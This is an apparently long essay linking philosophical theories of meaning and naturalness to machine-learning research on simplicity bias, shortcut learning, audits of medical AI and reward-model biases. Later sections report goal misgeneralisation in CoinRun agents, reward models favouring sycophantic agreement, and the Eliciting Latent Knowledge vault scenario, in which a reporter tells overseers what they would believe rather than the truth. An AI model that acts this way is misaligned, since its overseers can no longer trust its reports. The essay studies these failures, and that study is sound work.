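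Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that the thesis is false without some restriction, because of the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a learner has seen how a quantifier treats some situations, and ten others remain. The quantifier could treat those ten in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. Averaged over all these possibilities, any learner gets exactly five of the ten right. A learner can do better than chance on some quantifiers only by doing worse on others, and another learner could have the opposite strengths. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik therefore limit the thesis to "sufficiently natural spaces" of meanings, and they regard identifying these spaces as the central problem for their programme.

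This restriction matters for a theory of interpretation because ease of learning cannot explain what naturalness is if we must already know which spaces of meanings are natural before we can expect learners to agree.

The comparison with Kolmogorov complexity also supports the thesis less than it seems to. The invariance theorem allows two machines to rank green and grue in opposite orders, but the thesis requires a stable order, which nobody has proved for learners.

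The agreement between recurrent networks and transformers is evidence, but both learned from descriptions that researchers had chosen. A network that also received a signal for whether the number of red dots was even would have almost nothing left to learn about "an even number of". Conservativity is a case where such choices matter in practice, since the networks' encoding treated the two sets alike and people apparently do not. Animals may also differ from people. In related experiments, human adults learned monotone rules more easily than convex rules that were not monotone, while baboons learned both equally easily.

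### What an interpreter can infer

Suppose a linguist studying an unfamiliar language hears speakers accept a determiner for three, four, five and seven objects and reject it for one and two. "At least 3" fits these judgements, and so does "at least 3 but not 6". The linguist has good reason to prefer the first, because determiners in other languages don't have gaps of this kind. This prior about human vocabularies is well supported whichever explanation of the universal is right.

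It is still only evidence about what the word means. If speakers consistently rejected the word for six objects, the linguist should conclude that they had an unusual determiner. On Lewis's view, by contrast, the naturalness of a meaning helps make it the correct one. The explanations also appeal to how people and networks learn, what speakers need to say and how human eyes respond to light, rather than to objective resemblance between things or the properties of fundamental physics.

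The prior also doesn't help rule out the permuted interpretation. Quantifiers that depend only on number keep the same meaning when an interpreter permutes the objects, and a network that learns from the truth values of sentences would receive the same training on either interpretation.

Meanings like quus also pass the test. One example is a determiner that means "some" when there are fewer than 57 things of the relevant kind and "all" when there are 57 or more. It is conservative, depends only on number, and is upward monotone because both of its parts are. No input to the 2019 networks contained more than 20 objects, so any example of "some" would also have been an example of this determiner. The learning curves would have been the same for both, and only the networks' answers about larger collections could show which one they had learned.

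## Training experiments on which of several fitting rules a network learns

In many experiments, researchers deliberately build training data that two or more rules fit equally well, or nearly so, and train a network until it gets almost every example right. They then test it on examples where the rules disagree, and its answers can show which rule it learned. The training data correspond to a community's past use of a word, and the rules correspond to candidate meanings. Researchers don't have to rely on intuitions about what the network means. But the test answers, like the training data, are finite in number, so they only distinguish between rules that the researchers thought of.

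### How strongly networks favour simple functions

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Together they determine a function, which gives an output for every possible input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this correspondence the parameter-function map. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, they chose parameters at random, without any training, and counted how often each function came up.

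The main example was a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. In a random sample of ten billion, some functions came up again and again, though if all were equally likely, there would almost certainly be no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one comes up about once in 89 draws. If this formula holds for even the rarest functions, probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion can directly confirm only about the first ten.

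The common functions were simple. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's outputs as a string of 128 digits and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as one reads along the string. This is a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The length of the shortest logical formula for a function also correlated with its probability. Theory predicts an upper limit on the probability of a function f with complexity K(f),

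P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. This closely resembles Solomonoff's prior.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks with seven binary inputs on 64 of the 128 possible cases and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training cases, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test cases. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

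To check that the bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The altered network still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but it made many more mistakes on simple targets. This happens because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, complex functions as a group are no more likely than simple ones. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), each additional 20 bits of complexity makes the group 1,024 times more likely, and the network will usually find one of the many complex functions that fit. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that the same change also increased errors on handwritten digits and small photographs.

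Lewis's theory doesn't require such a strong bias. On his view, the best interpretation is correct no matter how many worse ones there are, whereas which of many functions a network learns depends partly on chance.

### Shortcuts

A bias towards simple functions helps when the intended rule is simple, but it can hurt when a simpler rule also fits the training data. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues named this kind of failure "shortcut learning", according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that they define a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails when the kind of data changes. A causal definition instead counts any feature whose correlation with the right answer is not causal. Neither definition mentions simplicity. The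 first also depends on people's intentions, because whoever sets the task decides what counts as a right answer in the new conditions.

The best-known early evidence that networks rely on the simplest feature comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). In one experiment, each example was a list of 50 numbers belonging to one of two classes. The sign of the first number gave the class. Each of the other 49 numbers also gave the class, but by a less simple rule, with the two classes alternating across five bands of values. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes, which is one for the first number and four for each of the others.

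After training, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Shuffling the first number, the simple feature, reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. The same happened with 249 complex features instead of 49. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the banded ones perfectly, so the networks were capable of using the banded features.

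A second experiment used pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four kinds of network relied entirely on the digits, even though a network that saw only the vehicles could classify 95.4 per cent of them correctly.

In a third experiment the simple feature was less reliable, giving the right answer at most 95 per cent of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95 per cent on new examples. Simplicity seems to have outweighed fit here, as Lewis thought naturalness could. But the networks got between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of their training examples right, more than the simple feature allows. They must have fitted many of the exceptions separately, and so learned something like a simple rule with a list of exceptions.

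*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar preference in images where texture matters most. Networks used a few cues that change gradually across the image instead of many fine-grained ones that predict better. The proposed explanation is that, during training, adjustments for a simple feature consistently go in the same direction, while those for a complex one fluctuate. The simple feature soon dominates, leaving little error from which to learn the complex one. Without the simpler cues, the networks could learn the fine-grained ones.

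*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), however, returns to the pictures of digits and vehicles and reports that networks do respond to the vehicles if one takes the top ranks in a spectral analysis as the most important features. If that is right, Shah and colleagues' result depends on how one trains or interprets the network.

### Texture against shape

Children usually extend a new noun to objects of the same shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers do the same. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In ordinary photographs shape and texture go together, so a network can learn "cat" from either. The researchers therefore made pictures that combined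 the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They concluded that networks rely too much on texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. The study included about 49,000 trials with 97 people.

The usual score divides the number of answers that match the shape by the number that match either shape or texture. It has serious faults. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. Many of the pictures are also hard to recognise, even for people. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the texture fills the background as well as the object, and that participants in the original study answered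 by clicking on silhouettes, which may have led them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, or removed colour. Twenty people and several networks then sorted 800 pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and CLIP learned from pictures paired with text.

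| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older network depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, which survives when a picture is cut into nine large squares but not into 36 small ones. Smoothing the pictures to reduce texture hurt its performance much less, but smoothing leaves some texture, so this result doesn't show that texture was unimportant. The 2018 experiment measured which cue a network follows when cues conflict, which may not be the cue it needs most in ordinary pictures.

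Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer examples of shape and texture. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. Six larger models from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, trained on much larger image collections, all preferred shape. So the claim that image networks rely on texture, which many later papers repeated, was at best true of some networks on one test.

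### Agents and the coin

The same problem arises for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

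This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. In another of their experiments, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they usually went to the gem, so colour mattered more than shape.

An interpreter who had watched the CoinRun agent only on the training levels could not have told whether its goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level. Naturalness would not obviously have helped, since being a coin is hardly more natural than being the end of a level, and "coin" may well take longer to define in terms of physics.

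### Easy to learn, short or natural

These experiments use several measures of simplicity, which can rank the same rules differently. If Shah and colleagues had used 1,001 alternating bands instead of five, their measure of complexity would have risen from 4 to 1,000. A program for the rule would hardly be longer, because it only has to divide by the width of a band and check whether the result is odd or even. Shah and colleagues note that the usual training methods fail on patterns with very many such bands. A rule can therefore have a short program and still be almost impossible for a network to learn.

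Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which a function's 128 outputs are listed, since a different order can make a regular string irregular. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their measures of complexity were correlated but differed in which regularities they detected.

Texture is often a better guide than shape to what a thing is made of, so a network that classifies a cat-shaped piece of elephant skin as an elephant is arguably using the more natural property in Lewis's sense. We call this a mistake because people intended the labels to follow shape.

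Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, build this dependence on the learner into their measure. They train a network on more and more examples and have it predict each new batch. The description length of a rule is the total number of extra bits needed to encode the data using the network's predictions while it is still learning the rule, compared with its predictions afterwards. A rule is simple if the network learns it quickly. Simplicity is therefore relative to the learner, as it is relative to the universal machine in Kolmogorov complexity and to the canonical language in Lewis's account. As Marty and colleagues acknowledge, a learner can contain any amount of prior knowledge about a task, so it can make almost any rule simple.

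### What changes the choice

Marty and colleagues used this measure to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. They assume that it follows the principle of minimum description length. If the intended rule takes ΔL more bits to learn than the shortcut, but saves ΔD bits on each training example because it predicts better, the network should change over at about

N = ΔL / ΔD

examples. The invented figures below show how different changes to training affect N.

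| | Extra bits to learn the intended rule | Bits saved per example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 2,500 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| More varied data | 2,500 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Pretraining | 1,000 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| Exact tie | 2,500 | 0 | no number is enough |

One test of the theory had networks classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. With few training examples the networks used colour, and with more they used shape. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed changeover points had a correlation of 0.976.

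In another version, each picture carried a small watermark from one of several sets. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise them one by one. The networks relied most on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which would fail in any new setting that used different ones. The intended rule was neither the simplest nor the best fit to the data, so no fixed balance between simplicity and fit would have picked it out at every size of dataset.

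When several rules fit the training data equally well, only a different kind of data can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) suggests how a few such exceptions can have a large effect. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that agree with it produce almost no error, so most of the remaining training signal comes from the exceptions. The same paper cites work by Katherine Hermann and colleagues (2024), according to which the feature a network relies on depends on both how well it predicts the labels and how easily the network can extract it from the input.

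Pretraining a network on a large and varied collection of data can make a complex rule easier to learn later, because the network has already learned parts of it. The results for CLIP and for Kim and colleagues' six larger models fit this explanation, though these models also differ from the older ones in design. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding guidance from language during training made image models rely less on texture and more on shape. The guidance may work by giving the network information about which categories people use, since people wrote the language.

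Architecture also matters, though less than the early discussion suggested. Kim and colleagues found that two image models whose design combines local details into larger patterns were more sensitive to shape than a plain vision transformer. But Burgert and colleagues found that a better training method alone raised the accuracy ResNet-50 kept from 28 to 62 per cent when images were split into 36 shuffled squares. When they trained the same architecture on other kinds of images, it relied most on texture for aerial photographs and more on colour for medical images. A network's preference among cues therefore comes partly from the data.

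Researchers have also tried to teach networks a simplicity prior directly. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones from fewer examples. If it then sees the strings a, aa and aaa, it could conclude that any number of a's is allowed, or only one to three. In 2023 McCoy and Griffiths had networks practise on artificial languages, most of them simple, and found that the networks generalised much better from small samples. They concluded that the networks had acquired a prior for simplicity.

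Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested this conclusion with 5,000 artificial languages, varying whether simple or complex ones came up more often in practice. Networks could do just as well when simple languages did not come up more often. Practice on a single language could even help as much as practice on all 5,000, if that language required a useful mechanism such as counting. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that could not develop a counter. Goodale and colleagues conclude that practice supplies mechanisms that later learning can use as basic operations. In Lewis's terms, this is more like adding a predicate to the canonical language than like increasing the weight on short definitions.

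None of these changes helps when the competing interpretations are equally simple. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network satisfies the logical rules its makers supplied, but under an interpretation they did not intend. Suppose the rule is that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and training rewards the network only for stopping correctly. A network that labels every red light "pedestrian" and every pedestrian "red light" will always stop when it should. This is the permutation argument again, with two labels in place of Billy and the Taj Mahal. Exchanging the labels makes the network no more complex, so a bias towards simplicity does not favour either interpretation, but a few labelled pictures of pedestrians could rule out the unintended one.

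## Shortcuts found in systems in use

Data collected for practical reasons can be ambiguous by accident, whereas researchers made the data in the training experiments ambiguous deliberately. Audits of finished systems, both commercial products and research models built in the same way, have found shortcuts that result from accidental ambiguity.

### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), intending it to recognise pneumonia from the lungs. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20 per cent of those without, so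 the hospital alone predicted the label well.

Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does ranking films by hospital when they all come from the same hospital.

| Test films | Network trained on both hospitals | Ranking by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 0.931 | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 | 0.5 |
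| NIH only | 0.733 | 0.5 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 | 0.5 |

The network did much better on the mixed films than on films from any single hospital, which suggests that it was partly recognising the hospital. Another network identified the hospital in more than 99.9 per cent of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Zech and colleagues then chose training films so that only the rates of pneumonia differed between the two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, scores rose on new films from those hospitals but not on films from Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the shortcut, though the Indiana score is imprecise because only 39 of the films from there showed pneumonia.

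COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of the problem. Early in the pandemic, many researchers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

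To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the most influential parts of each X-ray. They also trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays of uninfected patients to resemble those of infected patients, and the reverse. Both methods pointed to, among other things, the markers that show which side of the body is which. When the researchers swapped these markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect.

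Pathology models, which analyse images of tissue, have a similar weakness. Their makers want them to represent the type of tissue and cancer, but the images also differ in how each medical centre stains and scans its slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models and found that biological features outweighed the medical centre in only one, and only slightly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, for all but one of the ten, the centre could be predicted from the model's representation with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy.

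A model might represent the centre without relying on it for a diagnosis. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this by strengthening the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training data. They found that information about the centre did affect predictions for whole slides. A standard statistical correction gave no consistent improvement. Further training aimed at differences in stain and scanner worked better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that it raised the robustness score of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, in many cases to about 0.9. But this training was possible only because researchers already knew which differences the models should ignore.

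### Answering without the image

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. Their makers intend the answer to depend on the picture, but often it doesn't have to. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66 per cent right with the image and 38 per cent without it, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20 per cent. It had apparently been using familiar combinations of questions and options.

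The problem is widespread. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models of 2025 kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no images. A small text-only model trained on one benchmark's practice questions beat radiologists on that benchmark's test questions about chest X-rays. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified one of the cues, which was that the right option in some questions was noticeably longer than the others. Rewriting the options to remove this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

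These results show that models can often answer without an image, but not that they ignore one when they have it. To test whether they do, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and substituted another patient's X-ray in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes regardless of the image. Four other systems did use the image, but when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, they changed only 48 to 60 per cent of the answers they had originally got right.

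Swapping in a new X-ray changes the whole picture. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) instead erased only a lesion (an area of abnormal tissue) by filling it in with artificial tissue. As a control, they left the lesion alone and made an edit of the same shape elsewhere. A model that relies on the lesion should stop reporting it after the first edit but not after the second.

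They tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models were right about 83 to 89 per cent of the images that showed a lesion, but they also reported a finding in 41 to 62 per cent of the 219 images from which the lesion had been erased. No model reported a finding for a blank image, so the question alone was not enough to produce these answers.

Some erasures may have left traces of the lesion. Two specialists checked 36 of them and judged the lesion gone in 20. The models still reported it in 43 per cent of those 20, compared with 65 per cent of the other 16, so incomplete erasure explains only part of the result. The audit shows that the models' answers depend on something besides the visible lesion, but it doesn't identify the rule they learned.

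Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images of this kind. It wrongly reported only 9.6 per cent of erased lesions as present and was correct on 85 per cent of the images with lesions. But it was no better than the original model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each pair from one patient. A later version, trained on both edited and unedited images, did better on such pairs from a new hospital. But on a separate set of edited images, it reported 22 per cent of erased lesions as present, compared with 8 per cent for the earlier version.

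### Reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They intend the score to measure quality. In the usual method, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

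Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a question changes neither these probabilities nor the ranking of the answers, so this ambiguity is harmless. Ambiguity is more serious when another feature accompanies quality. If people usually prefer the longer of two answers because it is more complete, a reward for length may fit their choices almost as well as a reward for completeness.

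Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested one older and four recent reward models. To measure the effect of length, they had each model compare a wrong answer to a maths problem with a right one that was either concise or padded. The older model favoured padding. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, showed the opposite bias, preferring the wrong answer more often when the right one was padded than when it was concise.

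They also tested whether the models reward agreement with the user. The table covers only questions that each reward model judged correctly when the user made no suggestion. Ideally, the first column would be 0 per cent and the second 100.

| Reward model | Favours agreeing when the user is wrong | Favours agreeing when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
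| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

All five also penalised expressions of uncertainty, even in correct answers. Their scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer matched the style of particular language models.

Fein and colleagues tried to correct these biases by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a feature, such as padding, and removing that direction. For the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score on new data from 0.61 to 0.07. The method failed for agreement, because it could not reduce the models' agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing it with users who were right or causing other problems.

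Writing down the intended rule doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a separate weight to each trait on a list. It learned from another model's choices, guided by a written constitution that discourages sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), but still gave sycophancy a positive weight. When the researchers penalised sycophancy, the scores became less sensitive to users' stated opinions. To guard against other such biases, they also fitted a version in which no undesirable trait could have a positive weight, and their analyses gave similar results.

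Correcting one bias can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither. Reward models tend to give hedged answers low scores, so the language model may have shortened its answers partly by leaving out expressions of doubt.

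### What audits miss

Unlike laboratory experiments, these audits can show that shortcuts arise in data that nobody designed to produce them, and that these shortcuts can account for much of a system's apparent success. But the audits don't show how common shortcuts are, because researchers tend to audit systems they already suspect and to publish when they find something.

An audit also covers only the cues that someone thought to test and could change. Gurram and colleagues left out findings spread across the lungs because they could not erase them cleanly. Wang and colleagues built a set of 1,000 questions on which models did very badly without the image, but they call it "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts. To find questions that don't need an image, researchers often ask a model to guess without one. Asadi and colleagues found that models do worse when told to guess than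 when the question assumes that an image is present, so this check misses some of these questions.

Testing a system at a new hospital can help show whether it relies on a shortcut, but the result is not decisive. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that systems lost up to 24 per cent of their specificity (the share of people without a disease whom they correctly clear) at new sites. But patients and equipment differ between sites, so a system with no shortcut could also do worse. A shortcut can also work at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals too, so using sex as a cue would improve the score at both sites if more men than women were infected at each.

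Lamparth and colleagues proved a more general limit for reward models. When auditors test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, their results can be exactly the same whether the correction will succeed, shift the bias to another feature or go too far, even if they know the true quality of each answer. The outcome also depends on the language model that developers then train, which may produce answers unlike those in the collection. Auditors can distinguish these outcomes if they examine the trained model's own answers and measure features besides the corrected one, though this test covers only the features they measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to distinguish the outcomes.

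Another difficulty is that people often specify the intended rule only after they see what a system does. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists, among known shortcuts, networks that detect a collapsed lung by looking for a chest drain, which is a treatment for it. The drain is good evidence for sorting old X-rays but useless for finding untreated patients, and the labels don't specify which task the developers had in mind. Wang and colleagues note that a cue can be legitimate for one question and a shortcut for another.

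Auditors can reduce this problem by setting their standards in advance. Zech and colleagues did not do this, and added the ranking by hospital only after outside review. Gurram and colleagues kept a dated record of their rules, and reported that their erasures had failed their own quality test. But they designed the later version of their model after seeing where the first had failed, so its results on the earlier tests are weaker evidence than its result at the new hospital.

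### Interpreting from a narrow record

The pneumonia network was responding partly to which hospital a film came from. Someone who had seen its answers only on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH would probably have concluded that it was just detecting pneumonia. That reading is simple, fits the answers well and involves a more natural property than being a film from Mount Sinai, so a stronger preference for simple or natural readings would not have revealed the mistake. Films from a third hospital revealed it because they separated the effect of the disease from the effect of the hospital.

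Interpreters of people face the same risk when they have heard a word only in a narrow range of situations. Physicists who used the word "mass" did not have to distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass until they considered very fast-moving bodies. In such cases, a preference for natural meanings gives the interpreter a reasonable first guess, but only new situations can show whether speakers use the word that way.

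People, however, can often recognise their own mistakes. A radiologist who learned that a marker at the edge of a film had influenced her would presumably withdraw her diagnosis, which is good evidence that she meant the disease by "pneumonia" all along. The audited networks had no comparable way to withdraw an answer. The label "pneumonia" on the screen means the disease because doctors and developers use it that way, but their usage does not settle what the networks' internal states represent.

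## Attempts to read truth, not human opinion, out of a trained model

Suppose a pattern of activity appears in a language model when it processes true sentences but not when it processes false ones. The pattern may represent that a sentence is true, or that people would call it true. Researchers usually test such patterns on sentences whose truth people agree about, which doesn't distinguish the two interpretations. The interpretations differ only on questions that people get wrong or can't answer, which are also the questions where reading the model would be most useful. Neither interpretation is contrived in the way that grue is. What people would say is a fairly ordinary subject, and a model that predicts human writing has to represent a good deal about it. So a preference for natural contents does not obviously favour truth over opinion.

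### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. In some of these sequences the diamond stays safe, but in others a thief takes it and someone has tampered with the camera so that the picture looks the same. A predictor that forecasts the doctored picture correctly must somehow represent the tampering. The engineers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

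Christiano and colleagues make the problem precise by assuming that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They compare two reporters. The direct translator finds the predictor's variables for where the diamond is and converts their values into an answer. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the room contains the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

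The engineers train the reporter on cases that people can judge. The table shows what each reporter would answer.

| Case | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the room, and people can tell | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond stolen, and people can tell | no | no | no |
| Diamond in the room, but the labeller thinks it is gone | no | yes | no |
| Diamond stolen without a visible trace | none | no | yes |

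Both reporters fit the training data perfectly if the labellers make no mistakes. Otherwise, the human simulator fits better because it copies their mistakes. The case that matters most has no label because nobody can provide a reliable one.

### Penalties on length and on computing

A penalty on complexity may favour the direct translator when the predictor is small but the human simulator when it is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, and its length depends on that model alone. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but these definitions may get longer as the predictor's net grows. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that describes the world in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms or fields. Suppose the simulator takes 50,000 bits, the translator takes 5,000 for a predictor that uses rigid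 bodies, and each deeper level of description adds 20,000 to the translator. The translator is still shorter for atoms, at 45,000 bits, but for fields it takes 65,000, which is longer than the simulator.

Williams's argument about Pythagorean worlds, where "dog" would refer to numbers, has the same structure and the same gap, because the shortest definition may not grow as the obvious one does. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the translator's complexity has no obvious upper bound, and they acknowledge that the physical world's finite complexity limits their example. That claim is enough for them because they want a training method that works even in the worst case.

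The simulator may have a further advantage with a language model, which already computes what people are likely to write. A reporter could read off that result without containing its own model of a human.

A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning about the video. This saving could grow with the difficulty of the inferences, while the saving in length can never exceed the length of the human model. But if people need to make only easy inferences in the training cases, simulating them takes little computation, and searching through a huge predictor may take more. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether harder training cases would solve this.

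They also consider penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor produces its forecast video last. This fails if a robber rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalised for relying on late stages could therefore score well by answering "yes" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

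The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another strategy, which rewards reporters for being sensitive to what actually happens. If two worlds produce identical pictures but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, the simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator gives different answers. However, sensitivity doesn't ensure accuracy, because a reporter that got both worlds the wrong way round would be just as sensitive.

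### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in real models without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, which answers "Yes", and x⁻, which answers "No". The researchers record the model's internal activity for each, and subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements, so that the words themselves make less difference. They then fit a probe, a small function that converts the activity into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

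[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

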